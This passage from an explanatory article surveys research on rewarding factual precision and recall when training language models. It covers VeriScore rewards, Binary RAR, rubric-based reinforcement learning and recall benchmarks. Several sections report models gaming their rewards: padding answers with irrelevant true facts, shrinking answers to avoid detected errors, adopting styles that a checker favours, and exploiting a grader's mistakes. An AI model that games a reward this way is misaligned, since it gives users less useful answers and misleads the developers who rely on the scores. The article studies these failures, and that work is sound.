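| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
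| Precision, relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model trained on precision alone made more supported claims than the original, 30.0 against 23.5, and many more than the 17.5 it made after fine-tuning, although Chen and colleagues warn that such a reward invites brevity. GPT-4o still chose its answers only 43.5% of the time, which Chen and colleagues attribute to facts that were less relevant to the question.

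Adding general facts to an answer can raise its precision because they are usually more likely to pass the check than the answer's average claim. Suppose an answer has 12 supported claims out of 20, a precision of 60%. Adding ten general statements, each with a 95% chance of passing, raises the expected precision to about 72%, even though the eight unsupported claims remain.

In their early experiments, for example, the model answered the question "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying that he was an immigration attorney, that details of his work were not readily available, and that it could say more about immigration law. It then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law. Wildes is best known for fighting John Lennon's deportation from the United States in the 1970s. The answer had high precision and counted as detailed, but it told the reader almost nothing about Wildes.

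Adding the detail term without the relevance term made this worse. Supported claims rose again, to 38.3, and precision to 74.5%, but the win rate dropped to 36.9%. Chen and colleagues found that general statements with little relevance had inflated both the claim count and precision. At the detail term's weight of 0.01, going from 30 to 38 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward, so some of the difference between these two rows may be ordinary variation between training runs.

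The relevance term raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, to 54.4% and barely changed the counts of supported and unsupported claims. The model trained on precision alone had slightly better counts, with one more supported claim and 0.7 fewer unsupported ones, despite its lower win rate.

The model trained with all three terms and the small detail weight made as many claims per answer as the original (45.6), but about nine more of them were supported. The model with the larger detail weight made 15.2 more supported and 6.2 more unsupported claims per answer than the model trained on precision and relevance. That is worthwhile if a supported claim earns one point and an unsupported claim loses less than about 2.5. However, this model's win rate again fell below 50%. Chen and colleagues consider it reasonable either to leave out the detail term or to give it the small weight, and they chose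 the version without the term as their main model.

### How far to trust these results

No person checked these answers, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge and attribute to the cost. They used different models to check claims in training and testing, but both checkers followed the VeriScore procedure, so a weakness in that procedure could affect both. Tian and colleagues' human check is some evidence that training on automatic scores can produce real improvements, though their method and questions were simpler.

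The win rate is also an imperfect check on helpfulness. GPT-4o had preferred the answers of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, to those of a more precise model. The win rate averaged 54.4% but ranged from 65.2% on LongFact to 47.1% on Factory-Hard. Factory-Hard also had the largest increase in supported claims, from 7.8 to 20.2. The model couldn't look anything up, so the additional claims must have come from knowledge it already had or from more general statements. A win rate just under 50% suggests that at least some of them didn't help.

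*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* tried to reproduce the method with a tenth of the training steps, updating only a small set of added parameters. Precision rose from 35.8% to 36.9% on biographies and from 61.9% to 64.7% on factual instructions, while the number of supported claims per answer fell by about one or two. The reward hardly moved during training. As the paper says, this smaller run shows little about what the full training would do.

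In the reproduction, 36% of the trained model's biographies contained filler, meaning true but irrelevant claims, and answers with more filler earned a higher reward. But 36% was the lowest rate among the models that wrote long answers, which ranged up to 46%. The reward allowed filler, but this short training run doesn't seem to have increased it.

### Rewarding only answers without errors

A developer can also give no partial credit. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) give an answer a reward of 1 if a checking model finds no errors and 0 otherwise. They call this binary retrieval-augmented reward, or Binary RAR. The checking model compares the whole answer with passages from web pages collected in advance and looks for contradictions. It doesn't split the answer into claims, which makes it two to four times as fast as their VeriScore setup.

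The checker looks only for contradictions, so an invented detail that no page mentions can pass. PerplexityAI's unsupported statement about Kang Ji-hwan's charity donations would probably have received the full score. The final tests counted unsupported claims as errors and the error rate still fell, so the trained models don't seem to have relied much on such details.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. The hallucination rate is averaged over two sets of long answers. In AlpacaEval, a judge compares different answers to the same general instruction.

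| Training | Hallucination rate | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 54.7 |
| Fine-tuning on the most precise of eight answers | 60.9% | 55.7 |
| Preference pairs | 53.4% | 53.0 |
| Reward from a judge of general quality | 65.4% | 55.0 |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.2 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 53.9 |

The two factuality rewards reduced errors by similar amounts, but VeriScore lowered the AlpacaEval score by more than 12 points. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that models could exploit VeriScore by adding irrelevant facts and trivially true general statements, which agrees with what the Meta group saw. However, their VeriScore reward, as described, had no relevance term, so the comparison is with the precision-only version of the Meta method, not the version Meta chose.

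In biographies, Binary RAR cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The average biography therefore had about 16 fewer wrong claims, and a word count would overstate how much correct detail it lost.

This result is surprising at first, because an empty answer contains no contradictions and earns the full reward. What prevents it is a second part of the training objective, the KL penalty, which grows as the trained model's probabilities move away from the original's. For a reward *r* and a penalty weight β, the ideal solution gives each answer a probability proportional to

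(probability under the original model) × *e*<sup>*r*/β</sup>

When β is as small as 0.001, answers with a reward of 1 outweigh all others, so answers with detected errors practically disappear. The remaining answers are as likely relative to each other as before. The ideal model would therefore write like the original without its faulty answers, and empty answers would remain rare if the original hardly ever wrote them.

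Training a model only on its error-free answers would make its answers shorter. Suppose the original model writes 10-claim and 30-claim biographies equally often, and each claim has a 95% chance of being right. About 60% of the short biographies and 21% of the long ones would have no errors, so short biographies would make up nearly three quarters of the training set.

Actual training only approximates this solution, and a model can learn the shortcut before it gets there. Chen, Asai and colleagues report that with β at 0.001, a model learned to write very short, uninformative answers, and that raising β to 0.003 prevented this. The right value seems to vary between models, since they used 0.001 for their main 8B model. They also stopped training if the score on any general test dropped by more than 10%, so the reward alone doesn't explain why the answers stayed useful.

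The researchers also tried three other rewards. One was the share of claims that the sources didn't contradict, which the models exploited by making correct but less relevant statements. Another was the checker's rating of the whole answer from 0 to 10, which the models exploited by adopting styles that the checker rated highly. The third gave 1 if VeriScore was above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. It also lowered the quality of the answers, so a yes-or-no reward isn't enough by itself.

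### One reward for short and long answers

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used an all-or-nothing reward without a KL penalty. A long answer earned 1 only if the sources supported every claim, and the models' answers became brief. To discourage brevity, the researchers subtracted up to 0.2 for a lack of detail. Adding detail could therefore raise the expected reward only if it lowered the chance of a perfect answer by less than 20 percentage points. Ten extra claims lower that chance by up to 18 points if each is 98% likely to be supported, and by up to 40 points if each is 95% likely.

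The table shows two models before and after training. The supported count is the published number of claims multiplied by the published precision, and the unsupported count is the remaining claims.

| Model and test | Claims | Precision | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, LongFact | 22.6 → 14.7 | 89.9% → 97.3% | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |
| MiMo-7B, LongFact | 23.3 → 15.9 | 84.7% → 91.2% | 19.7 → 14.5 | 3.6 → 1.4 |
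| Qwen3-4B, biographies | 16.6 → 8.0 | 28.7% → 75.7% | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
| MiMo-7B, biographies | 19.7 → 11.3 | 19.1% → 27.2% | 3.8 → 3.1 | 15.9 → 8.2 |

The biographies improved greatly, especially Qwen's, which had about ten fewer unsupported claims and one more supported claim. On LongFact, where most claims were already correct, Qwen's answers lost six supported claims and about two unsupported ones. That is worthwhile only if an error subtracts more than about three times as much from the score as a supported claim adds to it. An all-or-nothing reward has this effect because an answer with even one error gets no reward, however much of it is correct.

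The share of perfect answers can also mislead. Wang and colleagues count a refusal as correct because it contains no unsupported claims. For Qwen's biographies, this share rose from 5% to 44%, but the model had learned to refuse about 30% of the questions, so it answered only about 14% of all questions without errors.

Wang and colleagues tried two other ways to restore the detail. In the first, a judge compared each answer with the untrained model's and rewarded the more informative one. The number of claims hardly rose, perhaps because the untrained model's long answers contained so many errors that the judge preferred the short ones. In the second, a term in the reward rose with the number of claims relative to the untrained model's answer. The answers got longer late in training, but this version was the least accurate of all on every long-answer test. That is to be expected, since the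 term counts false claims as well as true ones.

They also compared their yes-or-no reward with ordinary precision and found little difference. Precision gave slightly more accurate claims, and the advantage was limited when they counted whole answers. So the brevity in these experiments can't be due to the yes-or-no reward alone. The missing KL penalty may be part of the reason, although the models, questions and checkers also differed from those of Chen, Asai and colleagues.

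The two groups reward guessing on short questions very differently. Wang and colleagues gave 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer, so guessing has a higher expected reward than declining if the guess has more than a 10% chance of being right. Under Binary RAR, "I don't know" gets 1, the same as a correct answer, so a guess never scores higher than declining, and only the KL penalty keeps the model answering.

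Both approaches reduced wrong answers. With Binary RAR, Qwen3-8B declined to answer 55% of the questions in PopQA, many of which are about obscure subjects, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22% to 40%. When instructed to answer every question, it did as well as before training, so it hadn't forgotten the facts. The Qwen3-4B model that Wang and colleagues trained gave wrong answers to 29% of the general-knowledge questions in TriviaQA, down from 66%, and its accuracy rose from 34% to 45%.

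Wang and colleagues found that their other model, MiMo, learned these skills in order. Its wrong answers dropped steeply within the first 40 training steps, while its accuracy rose mainly after that. To test whether the caution would carry over to questions without an instruction to admit ignorance, they included the instruction in half of the training prompts and left it out of the test. The model no longer recognized any unanswerable questions. They recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt, the text that a developer places before every conversation.

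Training a model only on long answers can make it less cautious about giving short ones. In the small-scale reproduction of the Meta method, the original model declined 81% of SimpleQA questions and answered 15% wrongly, while the trained model declined 41% and answered 53% wrongly. Most of this change came from the fine-tuning stage, and the reward added almost nothing on short questions.

### Scoring sentences and reasoning steps

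All of these methods give each answer a single score, so when an answer is rejected, training makes its correct sentences less likely along with its errors. *Mask-DPO* (2025) addresses this by labelling each sentence as correct or incorrect. The model learns only from the correct sentences in the preferred answer and the incorrect ones in the rejected answer. But the method still chooses the preferred answer by its share of correct sentences, which can favour short answers.

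FactAlign, another method in the reproduction study, also trains on single sentences, but it labels whole answers by F1@K, with K set to 100. Few answers have close to 100 supported claims. For a biography with 12 supported claims out of 28, adding a claim raises the score if that claim has more than about a 9% chance of being right. This reward should therefore favour length much more than precision does. In the reproduction, however, the trained model wrote about as many claims as the original model, and its F1@K was no better.

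Other rewards check the reasoning that comes before the answer. *FARCA* (2026) gives 1 point for a correct final answer and subtracts 1 for a wrong one. It then adds the average fact-check score of the claims in the reasoning, or zero if there are none. Because this is an average, one well-supported claim can earn as much as twenty. Wang and colleagues found that checking every claim in the reasoning helped when the model worked from a supplied document but lowered performance on LongFact, possibly because the checker counted errors that the model later corrected. They got better results overall by having the model summarize its reasoning and checking only the summary.

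*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* combines precision with recall, using a checklist of facts that the original model is known to have. A further term discourages unfaithful claims outside the checklist. Together, these reward the model for including what it knows, but not for adding just any true statement. Rewards based mainly on coverage have the opposite weakness to those based on precision, and *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adds a precision term to correct it.

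## How can a scorer tell what an answer left out?

To measure recall, a checker needs a list of what the answer should have contained, and nobody has a complete one for an open question. When Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a recall test from real users' prompts in *VeriFact*, they excluded prompts such as one asking for the ten best restaurants in Tokyo, because so many different answers would be acceptable that no list could cover them.

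A few subjects do come with a full list. Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, asked models to explain decisions in Formula 1 races from timing data. For a question about a driver's tyres, the list holds the number of pit stops, the laps on which they happened, the tyre changes and the finishing position. In Portuguese, grok-4.3 had the highest precision of six models, 89%, but stated only 46% of the listed facts. In English its precision was almost the same, 88%, and its recall was 84%. (A content filter blocked 71 of the English prompts, so the two results don't come from quite the same questions.)

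Santillana also told five models to state every fact that the data supported. Average recall fell from 60% to 47%, and only two of the models improved. The study is a single-author preprint, and a result this odd needs to be replicated, but it suggests that users can't count on getting a complete answer just by asking for one.

Even this list is complete only in the sense that it holds everything a set of rules can extract from the timing data. It doesn't include a team's reasons for calling a driver in.

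### Four ways to set the target

For open questions, a scorer has to put something else in the denominator. Two hypothetical answers to "Who is Leon Wildes?" show how much the choice matters. One says he was an immigration attorney and adds 19 true statements about immigration law, much like the answer a precision reward produced in the Meta experiments. The other gives eight true facts about Wildes himself.

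| Recall is measured against | Answer about immigration law | Answer about Wildes |
|---|---|---|
| a fixed *K* of 20 supported claims | 20/20 = 1.00 | 8/20 = .40 |
| the median length of models' answers, here 10 claims | 20/10 = 2.00 | 8/10 = .80 |
| 4 aspects: his life, his practice, the Lennon case, his writing | 1/4 = .25 | 3/4 = .75 |
| a reference list of 12 facts about him | 1/12 = .08 | 6/12 = .50 |

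The useless answer wins because F1@K's recall counts supported claims whether or not they are relevant. A checker that discards irrelevant claims would fix this example, but F1@K has other problems. Liu and colleagues object that using one *K* for all questions overstates coverage on simple questions and understates it on complex ones. If only five facts are relevant to a question, an answer can reach a *K* of 20 only by padding. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, add that the score doesn't identify the missing facts, so a developer can't use it to see what to correct.

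**The median of models' answers.** Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, object that this target depends on which models are tested. Suppose the median is 20 claims, and adding a few models that make more claims raises it to 35. The recall of an unchanged answer with 20 supported claims then falls from 1 to .57. The ratio can also exceed 1, as in the table. The usual formula caps the ratio at 1, which hides the excess but leaves the target arbitrary.

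Marinescu and colleagues show how circular this can become. They had one model, Llama 3.3 70B, answer history questions from Reddit and questions about recent books. Its answers averaged 22 claims for the history questions and 23 for the book questions. *K* had the same two values, so the model's own answers had in effect set the standard.

**Aspects of the question.** In *Beyond Factual Accuracy*, Samarinas, Krubner and colleagues check each claim against a source, then match the claims to the aspects that a good answer should address. This shows that the immigration-law answer left something out. But aspects are broad. If a single claim is enough to cover "the Lennon case", an answer can get credit for mentioning the case without saying who won it. Jafari and colleagues also doubt that the wording of an open question can determine everything a good answer should cover.

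A **reference list** of particular facts gives the most informative result, because a developer can look at each missing item, but someone has to write the list. In the example, two of the eight true facts about Wildes earn nothing because they aren't on it. Dejl and colleagues build their lists from a set of documents and assume the documents contain all the key information. They warn that if the documents also contain misinformation, a model loses points for leaving it out.

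### Building and weighting a reference list

Jafari and colleagues automate the whole process with language models.

1. **Find documents.** For each question, a search retrieves the best-matching documents, from Wikipedia for biographies and mostly from Google for other subjects.
2. **Extract facts.** A model turns each passage into short statements. A program then groups near-duplicates and keeps one from each group.
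3. **Rate each fact.** A judge model gives every fact two ratings from 1 to 5. Relevance is how directly the fact helps answer the question, and salience is how central it is to the topic.
4. **Combine the ratings.** The program rescales both so that 1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 1, and adds them, with weights if the evaluator wants one to count for more. It can then keep the whole list or only the top of it.
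5. **Check the answer.** Another judge goes through the list and marks a fact as covered only if a careful reader who had nothing but the answer would be confident of it.

Ordinary recall counts every listed fact equally. Weighted recall counts each one by its importance:

weighted recall = (total importance of the covered facts) ÷ (total importance of all listed facts)

In a made-up example, four facts about Wildes have these relevance and salience ratings: he defended John Lennon (5, 5), he was an immigration attorney (5, 4), he ran a law firm (3, 3), and he had a certain hobby (1, 1). Their importance is 2, 1.75, 1 and 0. An answer with only the Lennon case and his profession has a weighted recall of 3.75/4.75, or .79. An answer with only the firm and the hobby has 1/4.75, or .21. Ordinary recall is .50 for both. Leaving out the hobby doesn't lower weighted recall because its importance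 is 0.

The extraction instructions influence the list before anyone rates it, because they call for facts that offer new insights or "something unusual about the topic" and discourage general statements. In the worked example given to the model, the source text begins by describing Adam Brody as an American actor. The example list gives his birth date, his breakout role, an award and a nomination, but has no separate entry for his nationality or profession. An answer that starts with these basics, as most biographies would, may get little credit for them.

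The salience and relevance ratings also overlap. The paper defines salience as how central a fact is to the topic, but the judge's instructions define it as how important the sentence is for answering the question, which is close to relevance.

### What the six models' scores show

Each cell in the table shows precision, ordinary recall, and the ratio of claims in an average answer to facts on an average list. The lists are short, averaging 11.4 facts for biographies, 7.4 for LongFact, and 10.2 for LongForm, a set of varied writing prompts.

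| Model | LongForm | LongFact | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.7%, 5.3%, 1.8 | 35.9%, 30.3%, 4.1 | 8.0%, 5.0%, 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.7%, 8.5%, 2.1 | 34.4%, 31.8%, 4.7 | 14.0%, 9.9%, 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.1%, 4.4%, 2.0 | 36.5%, 34.7%, 5.3 | 6.3%, 3.0%, 2.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.7%, 6.2%, 1.9 | 35.5%, 37.9%, 4.6 | 9.9%, 4.8%, 2.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.4%, 7.2%, 1.4 | 38.6%, 42.6%, 5.2 | 13.3%, 9.1%, 2.5 |
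| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 24.5%, 8.3%, 3.1 | 28.6%, 44.4%, 8.1 | 14.1%, 10.9%, 3.1 |

Jafari and colleagues conclude that models do substantially better on precision than on recall. That holds for every model on biographies and LongForm. On LongFact, however, Mistral, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini all have higher recall than precision, and the six models average 37% recall and 35% precision. (The paper's text also says that GPT-4o-mini had the lowest precision on LongFact. According to its tables, GPT-4o-mini had the highest and Gemini the lowest.)

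The comparison may not mean much anyway, because the two percentages have different denominators. An evaluator who doubled the length of every list by adding minor facts would lower recall even if the answers stayed the same.

The biography scores are much lower than others in this field. GPT-4o-mini gets a precision of 13.3% here, while Zhao and colleagues measured above 90% for GPT-4o on the same 183 people. GPT-4o-mini is a smaller model, which explains some of the gap, but the checkers also work differently. Zhao and colleagues' checker could search the web for a particular claim, while Jafari and colleagues check every claim against the documents they retrieved for the whole question. If those documents don't mention where someone went to school, a true claim about the school counts as unsupported. Unsupported claims were the largest group for all models and subjects, well ahead of claims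 that the evidence contradicted. The precision of 6% to 14% therefore depends as much on the retrieved documents as on the models, and it isn't comparable with scores from other checkers.

The claims-per-fact ratio is more useful because it shows how little completeness a model may gain by writing more. On LongFact, Gemini made about 60 claims per answer and GPT-4o-mini about 38. Gemini's recall was 1.8 points higher, but its precision was ten points lower. On a list of 7.4 facts, that recall difference means Gemini covered roughly one extra fact in every seven or eight answers, while making more than 20 extra claims in each.

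Models that wrote equally long answers also differed widely in how much they covered. In biographies, GPT-4o-mini and Mistral both made 2.5 claims per listed fact, but GPT-4o-mini covered nearly twice as much of the list. On LongForm, Llama 3.1 70B had the highest recall with two thirds as many claims as Gemini. These results show that an answer's length is a poor guide to its completeness, but because they compare different models, they don't show what would happen if one model wrote more.

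Jafari and colleagues found that models covered the few most important facts fairly well but were less reliable on the full list. They recommend combining both ratings, partly because models' recall was most consistent on the resulting lists. But a list that models cover more consistently doesn't necessarily better reflect what readers need. Comparing the ratings with readers' own would test this more directly.

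### Lists written by models and lists written by people

FactRBench, the benchmark that Liu and colleagues released with VeriFact, shows how much recall depends on the source of the reference facts. It has 1,096 prompts in two groups. For 649 prompts from real conversations with chatbots, four language models wrote answers, and every claim that passed a web check became a reference fact, giving an average of about 71 per prompt. For the other 447 prompts, which are questions from Reddit forums such as r/AskHistorians, the reference facts came from at least two popular human answers.

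| Model | Precision, chatbot prompts | Recall, model-written lists | Precision, Reddit questions | Recall, human-written lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 77.1% | 80.7% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 85.5% | 70.7% | 79.5% | 17.5% |
| Mistral 123B | 85.2% | 67.3% | 77.9% | 16.6% |
| Mistral 24B | 83.6% | 61.5% | 75.5% | 17.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 77.8% | 52.0% | 70.7% | 12.8% |

GPT-4o's recall is almost five times as high against the model-written lists as against the human-written ones. Liu and colleagues mark its score as possibly inflated because GPT-4o helped write the model lists. But the Mistral models, which contributed nothing to those lists, also covered about four times as much of them as of the human ones. Language models probably tend to mention the same things. The Reddit questions may also be harder, though precision fell by only four to eight points.

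GPT-4o's rank also changes, from first of twelve models on the model-written lists to fifth on the human-written ones, behind Mistral 24B. Its published overall recall of 52.4% is an average over the two groups, and would be about 47% if the groups were the same size.

Both kinds of list have flaws. If four models all omit something important, it won't be on their list, and no answer will lose points for omitting it. The human lists can include too much. A historian's aside in a popular Reddit answer becomes something every other answer is supposed to mention.

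Lists can also go out of date. In one of the paper's examples, a user asked why English isn't the official language of the United States. Llama 3.1 70B replied that the country had no official language at the federal level, without giving a reason. It scored 100% on precision and 34% on recall, which seems fair, since it restated the question without answering it. In March 2025, an executive order made English the official language, so a good answer today would need facts that the list doesn't contain.

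### Deciding whether an answer covers a fact

Even with a perfect list, a scorer has to recognize the same fact in different words, and it can't do that if the extracted claims have lost part of their meaning. One answer said that the price of gold could drop by 20% to 50% or more if demand for gold jewelry disappeared. SAFE, the web-search method, extracted the claim about the drop but left out the condition. Annotators found that about 13% of the claims SAFE extracted were incomplete, and about half of those were missing a condition.

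VeriFact adds a step in which three language models check for incomplete claims and for missing links between sentences, such as causes, and a model then rewrites the claims. With this step, 22.5% of claims were incomplete on a set of especially difficult answers, compared with 41.7% for the next best method. VeriFact also captured 87.1% of the facts that human annotators had written down for the same answers, compared with 77.5% for SAFE, whose extraction method it builds on.

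*LongRecall* (Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei, 2025) addresses how to match reference facts to claims in an answer. In its example, the reference list of European film directors includes Federico Fellini and Ingmar Bergman, while the answer calls Fellini "Il Maestro" and mentions a "Bergman Jr." A program that matches words misses Fellini and wrongly accepts Bergman. LongRecall first finds claims worded similarly to the reference fact, and a language model checks whether any of them states that fact. If none does, LongRecall repeats the check on claims with similar meaning.

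The table gives an F1 score for how well each method's matches agreed with the correct ones. The questions in QAMPARI and RoMQA call for lists of people or things, and ExpertQA has specialist questions answered in paragraphs.

| Method | QAMPARI | RoMQA | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching words | .78 | .66 | .01 |
| One prompt with both full lists (Gemini 1.5 Flash) | .52 | .36 | .42 |
| LongRecall (Gemini 1.5 Flash) | .86 | .80 | .53 |
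| LongRecall (Qwen2.5 32B) | .91 | .88 | .55 |

The single prompt did badly because the model often matched a reference fact to itself instead of to something in the answer. On QAMPARI, it reported a match that no other method found for 1,210 of 5,687 reference facts. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, judged which matches were "correct". Ardestani and colleagues chose it because its judgements agreed well with their own on 160 pairs of facts.

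Dejl and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about single prompts. They compared three ways of finding missing information and checked 50 outputs of each by hand. Splitting all the texts into claims and comparing every pair gave a fully correct output 48% of the time. Turning the texts into questions and comparing the answers did so 66% of the time, and asking a model in a single prompt what was missing did so 88% of the time. Length may explain the disagreement, since RoMQA questions have 108 correct answers on average, and Dejl and colleagues also found that the single prompt worked poorly when the documents were long. They also used newer models.

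They then scored five models' answers to 500 questions from Reddit's "explain like I'm five" forum. The most comprehensive model, gpt-oss-120b, scored .71 with the question method and .83 with the single prompt. The least comprehensive, Qwen 2.5 72B, scored .66 and .73. Changing the method moved gpt-oss-120b's score by .12, more than the gap between the best and worst models under either method, so a published recall figure is hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured.

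### Who decides how much detail is enough?

A judge needs some idea of how much detail to require before deciding whether an answer covers a fact. Ardestani and colleagues looked at cases where people and language models disagreed. One answer correctly described where the town of Pittston is but left out Luzerne County, which the reference named. People accepted the answer, but the models did not. They split the same way over an answer that covered one of two points about professional ethics. People were usually more lenient, so a recall score from a strict automatic judge may penalize omissions that a reader wouldn't mind.

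GAMUT, a benchmark from Meta, is an attempt to write such decisions down in advance. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) describes its 1,813 questions, which someone might ask smart glasses while looking at a dish or a car. Each question has a checklist of about 15 items, sorted into answer-critical, valuable and context tiers. When many facts would do, the checklist sets a minimum number rather than requiring particular ones. If seven dishes use an ingredient, naming any two might satisfy an answer-critical check, and each dish named also earns a smaller credit. Such interchangeable facts appear in 86% of the questions, which suggests that a checklist requiring each fact individually would often be wrong.

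GAMUT also penalizes a false statement more than an omission. An item that the answer meets earns 1 point, a partly met item 0.5, a missing one 0 and a contradicted one −2, and a contradicted item counts as two items in the denominator. If an answer meets four of six items, partly meets one and misses one, it scores 4.5/6, or 75%. If it contradicts the last item instead of missing it, it scores 2.5/7, or 36%. The penalty applies only to statements that contradict a checklist item. An invented detail about anything else doesn't lower the score, so a recall test of this kind can't replace a precision check.

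| Model | Score | Missing | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7% | 29.2% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.1% | 38.6% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 33.0% | 39.8% | 8.7% |

For all of these models, omissions far outnumber contradictions. Some omissions occur because the model didn't recognize what was in the picture. Gemini's score rose to 73.7% when the question named the subject instead of showing a picture.

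Gemini 3.1 Pro also drafted the questions and the checklists. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8, acting as judge, ranked all 14 models in the same order as Gemini did, so Gemini's grading didn't favor its own answers. Gemini could still have an advantage because the checklists started from its drafts of what an answer should include. A small in-house team revised the checklists because a general pool of annotators couldn't improve on the drafts.

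A few researchers and the models they use therefore decide how much detail an answer should include, and their decisions differ widely. The average list has about 7 facts for LongFact prompts, 15 items in GAMUT and 71 facts for FactRBench's chatbot prompts. The questions differ too, but surely not enough to explain a tenfold gap. Jafari and colleagues note that the right number depends on how much detail the user requested and needs, and anyone writing a list in advance can only guess at that. Someone who wants to confirm that Wildes was Lennon's lawyer needs one fact, while a biographer could use all 71.

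Sorting content into tiers partly solves the problem, because it separates what every reader needs from what only some readers want. Under GAMUT's weights, an answer with all the answer-critical content and nothing else would score about 60%, higher than every model in the test with pictures. Answer-critical content averages about six items, few enough for a short answer.

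## What happens when models are trained to cover more?

Models trained to cover more usually do, but they also write much longer answers with more errors unless the reward penalizes the extra text. This training often uses rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria much like GAMUT's checklists.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

A language model grades whether an answer meets each criterion. In the simplest version, the reward is weighted recall, with criteria in place of facts, so an answer that meets criteria worth 70% of the total weight gets 0.7. Some rubrics also list undesirable things with negative weights, and an answer earns those points by avoiding them.

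Rubrics let developers use reinforcement learning on questions that have no single correct answer, such as requests for medical advice. *RubricHub* (2026) is a collection of about 110,000 questions with rubrics that language models wrote. Its medical and writing questions average more than 30 criteria each.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had a model sort the criteria for 500 of these questions by what they check. Criteria that require something to be present, such as "Lists at least three symptoms", carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require something to be absent, such as invented eligibility rules, carried 8.6%. Only 3.6% of the weight was on criteria that require the grader to check whether the answer is true. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that a rubric can list the facts an answer should contain but can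 hardly list all the ways it could be wrong or bloated.

The 500 questions had about 26 criteria each, so an average criterion carried just under 4% of the weight, slightly more than all the truth checks together. On average, a false statement therefore lowers an answer's score by no more than meeting one more criterion would raise it. A second false statement may not lower the score at all, because a criterion such as "contains no medically incorrect statements" fails only once. As with a plain count of supported claims, adding a sentence raises the expected score if it has almost any chance of earning credit. But here true statements earn nothing if they aren't on the list of criteria, so a long explanation of immigration law wouldn't help an answer about Leon Wildes.

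The model doesn't see the rubric during training, so an easy way to meet its criteria is to mention everything they might cover. The original model in Mahmoud and colleagues' study met criteria worth about 25% of the weight on medical questions, and 75% when the researchers put the criteria into its instructions. Many criteria state the required fact, so the increase doesn't show that the model could have supplied those facts without them.

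### More complete answers with more errors

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical questions and, separately, on 19,806 science questions. Either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B graded the answers. Three newer models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then checked the results, which made it possible to distinguish the grader's mistakes from gaps in the rubric.

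As the grader, GPT-4o-mini made many mistakes, and the model being trained learned to benefit from them. Early in the medical training, the three checkers unanimously rejected 39% of the credit GPT-4o-mini had newly given. By the end, they rejected 65%. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Both graders made the same three kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for things an answer only implied, or mistook a related idea for the required one.

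The better grader didn't fix the gaps in the rubric. When the three checkers compared medical answers using the rubric, they preferred the trained model's on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, show why:

| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
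| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. It met 42.5% of the presence criteria by weight, up from 27.6%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on the criteria for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and a model can meet most of those criteria by telling every reader to see a doctor.

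The rating for factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00, but the share of false claims may not have risen. The judges' instructions define this rating by the number of false claims, with 7 for none, 5 for one or two and 3 for three or four. The drop therefore represents about one more false claim in an answer nearly three times as long. Mahmoud and colleagues also extracted and checked the claims for 200 of the questions. As the answers to a question met more presence criteria during training, the number of false claims rose (a correlation of .20), but the share of false claims hardly changed (−.01).

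The results were similar but milder on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41, and answers grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues say the smaller effects fit with HealthBench's better-balanced rubrics, where absence criteria carry 22.5% of the weight. But the rubrics can't explain the ratings, because the judges didn't use a rubric and the model hadn't trained on HealthBench. The ratings more likely fell less because the answers grew less.

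Mahmoud and colleagues ran each version of the training only once, and they acknowledge that their analysis of the criteria shows only correlations. Testing for causation requires changing the reward.

### Paying for precision as well

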